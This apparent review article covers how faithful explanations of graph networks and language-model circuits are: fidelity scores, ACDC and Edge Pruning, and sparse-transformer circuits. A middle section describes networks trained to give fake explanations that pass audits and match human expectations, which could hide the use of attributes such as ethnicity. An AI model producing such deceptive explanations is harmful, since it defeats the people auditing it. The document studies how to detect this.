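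In the nitrotoluene example, the draw removes neither of the two explanation bonds 81% of the time, one 18% of the time, and both 1%. Suppose removing one nitro bond lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, while removing one ring bond lowers it to 0.80. The robust Fidelity+ is then 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.078 for the nitro group and 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.024 for the ring bonds. The nitro group now scores more than three times as high as the ring bonds, whereas the original scores were 0.60 and 0.55. This improvement depends on the probability falling less when one ring bond is removed than when two are.

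Zheng and colleagues tested the new scores on four datasets with known correct explanations. They damaged each correct explanation by dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, then checked whether the scores got worse as the explanation moved further from the correct one. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and that distance for two types of network, GCN and GIN. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, both artificial datasets, the network labels single nodes instead of whole graphs.

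| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The original scores worked well for GIN on MUTAG but were nearly useless for GCN on the same molecules. The robust scores were almost perfect in seven of the eight combinations that Zheng and colleagues tried. The exception was GIN on Tree-Grid, where all the scores ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order, possibly because GIN generalises poorly on that task.

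These results mainly show that the robust scores detect missing edges, because Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation at a fixed rate of added irrelevant edges and then averaged the correlations. They fixed the rate because fidelity ignores the size of an explanation, a limitation they say their scores share. The robust scores also don't solve the default-class problem, since a graph without a house still has no house after losing a tenth of its edges.

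Some researchers defend the ordinary scores as a way to compare methods rather than to certify explanations. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reports both scores at several levels of sparsity and describes them as comparative measures under a shared procedure. This would be a good defence if the distortion affected every explanation equally, but the GCN results suggest that it doesn't, since the ranking was wrong.

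A shared procedure can also favour one method over another. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out two ways to remove an edge. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours and a researcher removes two of the edges. If the researcher deletes them from the graph, the remaining message counts in full. If the researcher keeps the edges but sets their messages to zero, the remaining message still counts for only a third.

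Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges by importance using each kind of removal, then scored both rankings under each kind. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network where the two kinds can differ, each ranking had the higher deletion score under the kind of removal used to build it. With GNNExplainer, a popular explanation method, this happened in only four of the 11. They don't regard either kind as the correct one, because the two measure different things. But a method can score better just because it defines removal the same way the evaluator does.

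### Irrelevant edges at no cost

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, proved that Fidelity+ and its robust version don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Their example is a long line of nodes and a one-layer network, so only the immediate neighbour can influence the node at the end. A correct explanation contains one edge, and a bad one contains the entire line. Deleting either explanation cuts the end node off from its neighbour, so both have the same Fidelity+. The robust version removes the one relevant edge with the same probability regardless of how many other edges the explanation contains, so it also gives both the same score.

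They confirmed this with GSAT, a network that outputs an explanation along with its prediction. When they enlarged its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100. They proposed deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges instead of a fixed proportion. If one edge is relevant and the evaluator deletes one at random, the chance of deleting the relevant edge is 1 in 2 for an explanation with two edges and 1 in 20 for an explanation with twenty. With a fixed number of deletions, the score fell from 54 to 34 when the same GSAT explanations were enlarged.

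Another proof concerns explanations that are perfectly faithful in a strict sense, meaning that no change outside the explanation affects the output and every change inside it does. Some graph networks are injective, which roughly means that they never give two different graphs the same internal representation. If an injective network classifies whole graphs, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the entire graph. This is true whatever the network has learned, so the explanation contains no information about what it learned. A useful explanation has to give up some fidelity to be smaller, and the proof doesn't determine how much.

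### Networks that explain themselves

Self-explaining graph networks such as GSAT work like the selector-predictor pairs used for text and images. An extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone, so the explanation is supposed to be faithful by design.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the networks and the scores. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the classifiers in popular designs seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

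One reason is that information leaks into the classifier from the rest of the graph. Many extractors give unimportant edges a low weight instead of zero, and some pass on node descriptions that already include messages from outside the subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues tried to close these leaks. Pooling only over the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, but forcing exact zeros on GSAT reduced its accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%.

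A worse failure is possible even without leaks. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) constructed graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled by whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, connected to nothing. The extractor selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red and the green node otherwise. The classifier then maps violet to one label and green to the other. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. The selected node encodes the label, as do the single pixels chosen by image selectors.

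Five published designs, including GSAT, can provably reach the lowest possible expected loss with such explanations. The proof assumes that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections and that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class. Swapping the roles of the green and violet nodes would not change the loss, so two equally good networks could use the same node to "explain" opposite labels.

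The explanation hides the colour count that decides the label. A similar explanation could mislead someone checking whether a network used a protected attribute, such as ethnicity.

### Known fakes and the scores that missed them

Azzolin and colleagues used this weakness to test the faithfulness scores. They trained three self-explaining designs with an added penalty that pushed the extractor towards an irrelevant explanation chosen for each class. They used the coloured graphs, MUTAG, and graphs made from handwritten digits and from film-review sentences. The chosen explanations included background pixels for the digits and a comma or full stop for the reviews.

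The networks learned the fake explanations almost perfectly in 11 of 12 cases, and their accuracy was usually close to that of normally trained networks. On the digits, one design reached 95% accuracy, up from 42% with normal training, though that normal training had been very unstable. Encoding the label may therefore be easier to learn than selecting useful evidence. In a separate experiment, networks were trained to output the explanations that people expected while also relying on other features, so agreement with human judgment doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

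They then measured how often each score would lead an auditor to reject the fakes. For sufficiency scores, the auditor rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 alterations to the rest of the graph changes the predicted label. For Fidelity+, the auditor rejects it if removing the explanation leaves the label unchanged. The table gives the rejection rates for one of the designs, SMGNN. With an ideal score, the auditor would reject every fake.

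| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 20% | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Digits | 58% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 5% | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Film reviews | 44% | 8% | 4% | 54% |

Robust Fidelity− fails on the coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, while the label depends on the number of nodes. Ordinary Fidelity− can fail because a graph reduced to its green node has no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes therefore don't outnumber red ones, so the extractor selects green again and the label stays the same. Fidelity+ can mislead because deleting the green node may remove the classifier's signal, which makes the node look necessary.

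EST, the extension sufficiency test, is the score that Azzolin and colleagues proposed. It looks for the largest change in output among all the graphs that contain the explanation and are themselves part of the original graph:

$$\text{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here f is the whole network, including the extractor, and d measures the difference between two outputs. One such graph keeps the green node and all the blue nodes but drops the red ones. Blue nodes then outnumber red ones, so the label flips and EST rejects the explanation. There are far too many of these graphs to test them all, so in practice EST samples them. In a hard case, taking more samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the rates for other scores levelled off at around 17% or didn't improve.

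EST was the most consistent of the scores, but it still accepted about half of the fakes on two of the four datasets. It can also reject a good explanation when one of the sampled graphs is too unlike the training data, a trade-off Azzolin and colleagues accept in order to catch more bad ones. On the digits, though, a normally trained GSAT gave explanations that did pick out the digit, and EST rejected only 2% of them.

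### Degeneration without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs normally, without target explanations. On the coloured graphs, SMGNN was 99% accurate, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations, many of them made up of green and violet nodes. On the digits, SMGNN was 87% accurate but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected nearly all of its explanations. On film reviews, a design called DIR was 82.5% accurate but highlighted punctuation and common function words. DIR falls outside the proof because it always keeps a fixed share of the graph.

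These networks had no attacker, but Azzolin and colleagues chose training settings that strongly encouraged small explanations. They cut the share of the graph that DIR keeps from 60% to 10% on the reviews and from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs. The results therefore show what can happen when researchers push for sparsity, but they don't establish how common the problem is under the designs' usual settings. Not every network degenerated. SMGNN consistently highlighted emotional words in the film reviews, and EST rejected only 4% of its explanations.

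GSAT had a rejection rate of zero on the same reviews because it returned the entire graph as its explanation. EST can't reject this explanation, since no other graph lies between it and the original. More generally, EST doesn't detect irrelevant parts included with the relevant ones, so it still needs a separate check on size.

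## Circuits in ordinary language models

A circuit is part of the network, whereas explanations of graph networks select part of the input, so researchers test a circuit by switching off the other components rather than by deleting atoms or words. The best-known example in a language model is Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. It performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI), completing the sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. The full model assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on 99.3% of such sentences.

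### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the prediction. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced what that head sent to the output with what it sent on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. For three heads in the late layers, this sharply reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. These heads attend to the right name and copy it, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Using the same technique, they found that four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and that these four depend on other heads that detect the repetition.

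The circuit therefore describes a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It also includes two negative heads, which lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong. Another eight heads are backups, which take over if the name movers are knocked out.

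Some of the evidence for this account doesn't depend on the circuit's overall score. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the model's representation of a name through each head's weights and looked at which words the result favoured. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The overall score of 87% comes from a test that mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, using averages over sentences that contained three different names. The test left all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLPs running. These are blocks that process each word position separately, and the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads together with all the MLPs, whose role the circuit doesn't explain.

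### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had learned from the backup heads that a circuit can score highly and still omit part of the mechanism, so they set three criteria for a circuit. In the formulas, M is the model, C is the circuit, F is the average logit difference, and K is a set of heads to knock out.

Faithfulness, their name for fidelity, requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the model:

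$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when they lose the same heads:

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Minimality requires every head v to make a difference, at least once some other heads have gone:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

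For minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's, which is a low bar.

Completeness was the hardest to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues knocked out heads at random or a class at a time. They then built the knockout set K one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the full model as large as possible. This search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The sets mostly mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues left them unexplained. The smaller circuit used for comparison, which had already failed the easier knockouts, had similarly large gaps under this search, so both circuits failed the strictest test by similar amounts.

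### Automatic search

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output, which gives GPT-2 small 32,923 edges. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, testing each edge by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted sentence, such as one with three unrelated names. If G is the model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without that edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

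$$D_{KL}(G \parallel H') - D_{KL}(G \parallel H) < \tau$$

The threshold τ limits how much error each removal may add. It doesn't limit the total, which can build up over thousands of removals.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, one run kept nine heads, all of them in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but missed the negative heads. A run with a much lower threshold kept 443 edges and recovered the negative heads, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not included.

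Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced a method that adjusts all the edges together. Each edge from component j to component i gets a number z between 0 and 1, and component i receives

$$\sum_j \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

where y is a component's normal output and ỹ is its output on a corrupted sentence. Training adjusts the z values to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while pushing sparsity towards a target. Rounding each z to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit.

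With zero ablation, both methods perfectly recovered the circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. This is good evidence that automatic search can work, although the correct circuits had only 10 and 15 edges.

### Sparsity above 98%

In a graph with many edges, large differences in circuit size look small when expressed as sparsity. If the graph has 32,923 edges, any circuit with 658 edges or fewer has a sparsity above 98%. On IOI, Edge Pruning matched the fidelity of an ACDC circuit and raised sparsity by only two points, from 96.8% to 98.8%, but the ACDC circuit had about 2.65 times as many edges.

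Sparsity also depends on what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, a sparsity of 82%. If each head counts separately at each word position, the sparsity is 98.9%. Conmy and colleagues translated the circuit into 1,041 edges, which gives a sparsity of 96.8%.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, for evaluating expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". By coincidence, this circuit also has 1,041 edges, out of the model's 3,872,820, so its sparsity is 99.97%. Understanding either circuit would still require studying 1,041 edges.

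Circuits with the same sparsity can differ greatly in quality. The table gives results on IOI from Bhaskar and colleagues, who ran each method on 200 examples. EAP quickly estimates the importance of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes.

| Method | Sparsity | KL divergence from the model | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.6% | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
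| ACDC | 96.6% | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 96.6% | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues give a KL divergence of 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. Two of the three circuits did worse.

### The same circuit above 100% and below 0%

Fidelity does separate these circuits, but the scores depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then re-scored the IOI circuit under different measurement choices.

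| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to switch off | Heads | Edges | Much higher |
| Stand-in value | Average over sentences with unrelated names | Value from one such sentence | Lower, though not clearly so for edges |
| Distinguish word positions | Yes | No | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
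| Order of calculation | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Scores ranged from above 100% to below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers might have chosen different edges if they had seen these scores.

The scores above 100% are especially awkward because they come from the test that best fits the original hypothesis. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular word positions. But they tested it by switching off whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues switched off those connections too, the median score was well over 100%. They recommend testing a circuit at the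 level at which its discoverers specified it.

Keeping whole components can also make a circuit look much better than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on the Pythia language models to find circuits that copy a sequence of words. In their largest model, they started with the edges that ACDC had selected under all the conditions they tried. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they also kept every other outgoing edge of the components involved. This choice can shift a score in either direction, so readers can't correct for it without repeating the test.

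### Errors that cancel

A circuit can score above 100% by leaving out a component that works against the right answer. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference, a weaker head adds 1, and a negative head subtracts 1. The full model's logit difference is 5. A circuit without the negative head has a difference of 6, or 120% of the full model's. Removing the weaker head as well brings the difference back to 5, so the smaller circuit scores exactly 100% even though it omits two heads that the model uses.

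Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit left out the negative heads and the backup heads. The circuit's output closely matches the model's, possibly because the effects of these omissions cancel out, but the researchers did not test this.

Conmy and colleagues found overshooting in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The full model's logit difference was 0.48, and a 258-edge circuit from ACDC had a logit difference of 0.58, or 121% of the full model's. They also built a 37-edge circuit from connections that earlier researchers had proposed but lacked the software to test. Its logit difference was −1.6, or about −330% of the full model's.

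A search that maximises the logit difference favours circuits that overshoot the model's own value. When Conmy and colleagues ran such searches on IOI, they got logit differences above 15 from small circuits, compared with about 4 for the full model on the same sentences. The edges also matched the hand-found circuit less well. ACDC scored 0.59 when it used the logit difference and 0.87 when it minimised the KL divergence, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. The KL divergence penalises overshooting, and Conmy and colleagues considered it the least flawed measure they tried.

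Errors on individual sentences can also cancel out. In this invented example, the circuit is far off on two of three sentences, but its average is perfect.

| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 120% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 400% |
| Average of the differences | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Averaging the three percentages gives 184% instead, mostly because of the third sentence. The model's own difference on that sentence is small, so dividing by it magnifies the error. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across sentences, and encourage researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

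Accuracy can hide the same problem. The CodeLlama circuit was 79.25% accurate and the full model was 82% accurate, but they gave the same answer on only 90% of expressions. If every answer was either "True" or "False", the circuit was wrong and the model right on about 6% of expressions, and the reverse was true on about 4%. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit with perfect fidelity can misrepresent the model's computation.

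### Counterexamples to the criteria

Completeness and minimality should catch some of the circuits that faithfulness lets through. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research programme on AI alignment, showed that the formulas for these criteria can give strange results even in tiny models. In one example, node A performs the task perfectly alone. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants cancel when both are present, but with only one of them the sum is wrong and the model fails. The table gives the results under zero ablation, where F = 1 is perfect performance.

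| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A, +1 and −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit in the middle row contains the only node that matters, yet it counts as incomplete, and removing a node makes it complete. This happens because the completeness formula includes the case where K is empty, which is the test for faithfulness, so any circuit that performs badly is incomplete by definition. The formula also doesn't test the effect of adding a component, although that is the obvious way to repair an incomplete circuit.

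The circuit in the last row meets all three criteria, but so does the smaller circuit inside it. The minimality formula tests the effect of one node at a time, and removing either constant alone does a lot of damage. If the two constants were drawn as a single node, the same circuit would no longer be minimal. Niels and Iván suggest testing the removal of whole groups of nodes. That would fix this example, but a large circuit has far too many groups to test them all.

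These examples show that passing all three tests doesn't rule out irrelevant parts. They are toy models, so we can't tell from them how often trained networks contain constants that cancel.

### Working paths that sparsity removes

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated how a search can drop one of two working paths to the same answer. They used a tiny transformer in which either of two heads can trigger the output. If the heads output x and y, each 0 or 1, the next layer computes

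$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, so the layer acts as an OR gate.

When both heads output 1, a correct circuit should include both. ACDC drops the first head it tests because the output is still 1 without it. It keeps the other because removing that one too would change the output to 0. The resulting circuit has perfect fidelity and is sparser than the correct one. Which head it contains depends only on the search order.

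A method that ranks components by gradients found neither head, because with both heads on, the ReLU receives −1 and small changes to either head leave its output at zero. A method that learns a mask over components found one of the two heads and added several unnecessary nodes. Conmy and colleagues say that the toy problem has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which improvements would help with real language models.

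Backup heads are a natural version of this problem. Niels and Iván describe a model in which node B₁ does part of the task and suppresses B₂, which would otherwise do the same job. The completeness criterion requires a circuit to include B₂, even though B₂ contributes nothing while B₁ is working. They think people can reasonably argue for or against this requirement. Whether to include B₂ seems to depend on the purpose of the explanation. An account of how the model normally reaches its answers can leave B₂ out, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about it, because B₂ would take over if only B₁ were removed.

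### Predictions and hypothesis tests

Despite these problems, published circuits are far from arbitrary. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a new kind of error. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result still supports their account.

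Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into compiled models came close to the ideal, while those found in trained models, including the IOI circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

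### Beating random sets of edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their own circuits with random ones. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the task was to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. Three runs per model for each of these five conditions gave 75 circuits.

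Every circuit outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. The circuits also appeared necessary. When the researchers ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

If ACDC had picked edges at random, any given circuit would have had about a 1% chance of beating all 100 random sets. All 75 circuits did, which effectively rules out luck, so ACDC was finding edges that matter for the task. But random edges are a weak baseline, because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew them from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. The standard mechanism for copying needs a chain of at least three edges, from the input to a head that attends to the previous word, from there to a head that finds the earlier occurrence, and from there to the output. Circuits in the largest model kept about 2.8% of the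 edges, and a random set of that size contains any particular three-edge chain about once in 45,000 draws. Even if several hundred chains would work, most random sets would contain none.

Disconnected edges can be a problem for serious methods too. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that scores each edge separately. Its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy when they were the same size as the ACDC circuits.

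The comparison is also uneven because ACDC tests thousands of edges to reach a good score, while each random set is scored only once. A stricter baseline runs the same search on a network that lacks the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues did this with a small model that had learned to continue repeated sequences. They shuffled the weights within its layers, which disrupted what it had learned, and then searched the shuffled network for circuits that reproduced the original model's output.

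All the methods did much better on the trained model, which suggests they were using something it had learned. But the mask-learning and gradient-ranking methods also made progress on the shuffled network, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this as evidence that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Beating random edge sets can't rule this out, since a mechanism created by the search would also beat them.

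Finding a circuit that works does not show that it is the only one. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs on words from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average almost as accurate on another run's test data as on their own.

Circuits for rare and common words also had different edges. To test whether the model copies these words by different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found under only one condition to the edges shared by all five. The added edges improved accuracy under the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as under their own, so they were hardly specialised. The procedure can detect real differences, since it found them in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

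They concluded that ACDC samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, and recommended repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This made the result more stable and raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But a majority vote can discard a real mechanism. If a model has three interchangeable paths and each run picks one at random, then over many runs each path will appear about a third of the time, and the vote will remove all three.

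## Very small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Even a correct circuit of 26 attention heads or 1,041 edges leaves a lot to explain. Single neurons are no easier to interpret, because most respond to several unrelated things and connect to thousands of other components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. They trained small language models in which most weights, the learned numbers that connect one component to another, are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and some circuits are small enough to draw on one page with every connection shown.

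These circuits do very well on both size and task performance. In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which found that such circuits can still misrepresent what the model does. The main cause seems to be the search for circuits rather than the sparse training.

### Pruning to a target loss

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually raised the share of zeros over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

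They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node here is much smaller than an attention head. It can be a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or a point where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream, the list of numbers that components use to pass information to each other. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

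The search, which they call pruning, gives each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays in the circuit, and otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where k is the number of nodes kept, λ sets how heavily size counts, and the task loss is the average of −log p, with p the probability of the right answer. Finally, they choose k so that the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

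The task loss compares the circuit's output with the correct answers, whereas ACDC and Edge Pruning compare it with the full model's output. A circuit can therefore lower its task loss by giving correct answers where the model gives wrong ones. For this reason, Zhang, who adapted this search to vision models, trained circuits to match each model's decisions.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted text equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges at any given task loss. Some of this reduction is automatic, because any set of nodes has fewer connections when most weights are zero. Zhang found nothing beyond this effect in vision models that had most of their weights removed after ordinary training. These models' circuits contained about three times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer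 at 90%, but slightly more nodes. The advantage in weight-sparse language models probably doesn't come only from counting edges, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits.

### Closing a quotation mark with 12 nodes

One circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand has 12 nodes and nine edges. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

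A later attention head combines the two signals. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. This head takes its key from the neuron that detects quotation marks, so it attends to the opening mark. It takes its value from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds of mark, so it copies the kind to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching closing mark.

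Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient by freezing every other node at its average activation, and the task loss stayed low. They checked that the circuits were necessary by removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model, which severely damaged its performance. But a circuit can pass both checks and still misrepresent the model. The search selects circuits for sufficiency, so passing that check adds little evidence that a circuit is accurate. Passing the necessity check shows that the model uses those nodes, but not that it uses them in the way the diagram indicates.

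Testing a prediction about the full, unpruned model provides better evidence. Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. If the full model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause an error. The full model made this error, and its failures closely tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment also caused it to close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability as well.

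Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. They acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, which requires that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text without harming performance. In early experiments, they found this stricter test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

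They defended mean ablation partly because unnatural activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. The argument is good when the circuit was chosen in advance, but weaker when it was found by a search, because the search selects for the rare circuits that unnatural activations help. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10³³ possible ten-node circuits, so an optimiser could find even very rare cases.

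### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Drori trained three sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers, on short, simple stories. In the sparse models, between one in 500 and one in 64 weights were nonzero. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the IOI task, and to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

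To see what else pruning could find, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version. The correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," became "is", and with "rita" in place of "leo" it became "when". A model trained on stories is unlikely to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning that it typically gave the nonsense answer a probability above 95%.

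The real pronoun task needed only about ten nodes for a similar loss, which Drori considered somewhat reassuring. A nonsense task serves as a kind of random baseline for how many nodes a search needs to produce a behaviour the model doesn't have. The real circuit's smaller size is therefore some evidence that pruning found something in the model. A 30-node circuit for the real task would have been much less convincing, although 30 nodes is still very few. The model must already distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns, so the nonsense circuit may reuse that part and connect it to different words.

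Earlier vision research had shown that choosing which random weights to keep can produce a working network, without any training of the weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) used masks to delete some weights from random networks and leave the rest unchanged. One such network classified handwritten digits with 80% accuracy and small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) with 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing on either. Optimising the mask directly raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.4%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) then found masks that matched the performance of a trained dense network. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), a masked 50-layer network with random weights did as well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as a smaller, trained 34-layer network.

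These masks choose among individual weights in large networks, so they don't show that ten nodes from a random network could match pronouns.

### Missing attention and changed roles

A circuit may also work differently from the model on a task that the model can do. One of Drori's pronoun circuits used a single attention head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every position.

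The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose the prompt has seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the value is 7 at the name and 0 elsewhere. A head that attends only to the name passes on 7, while a head that averages passes on 1. This weaker signal still indicates the right pronoun. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend selectively to the name, although doing so is a central part of what the model does.

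Other nodes were in the circuit but had a different role there. The table gives three of Drori's examples.

| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | Node's activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| "him" or "her" | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| "him" or "her" | At the end of the prompt, depends on the gender of the first name | At the end of the prompt, doesn't depend on the first name |
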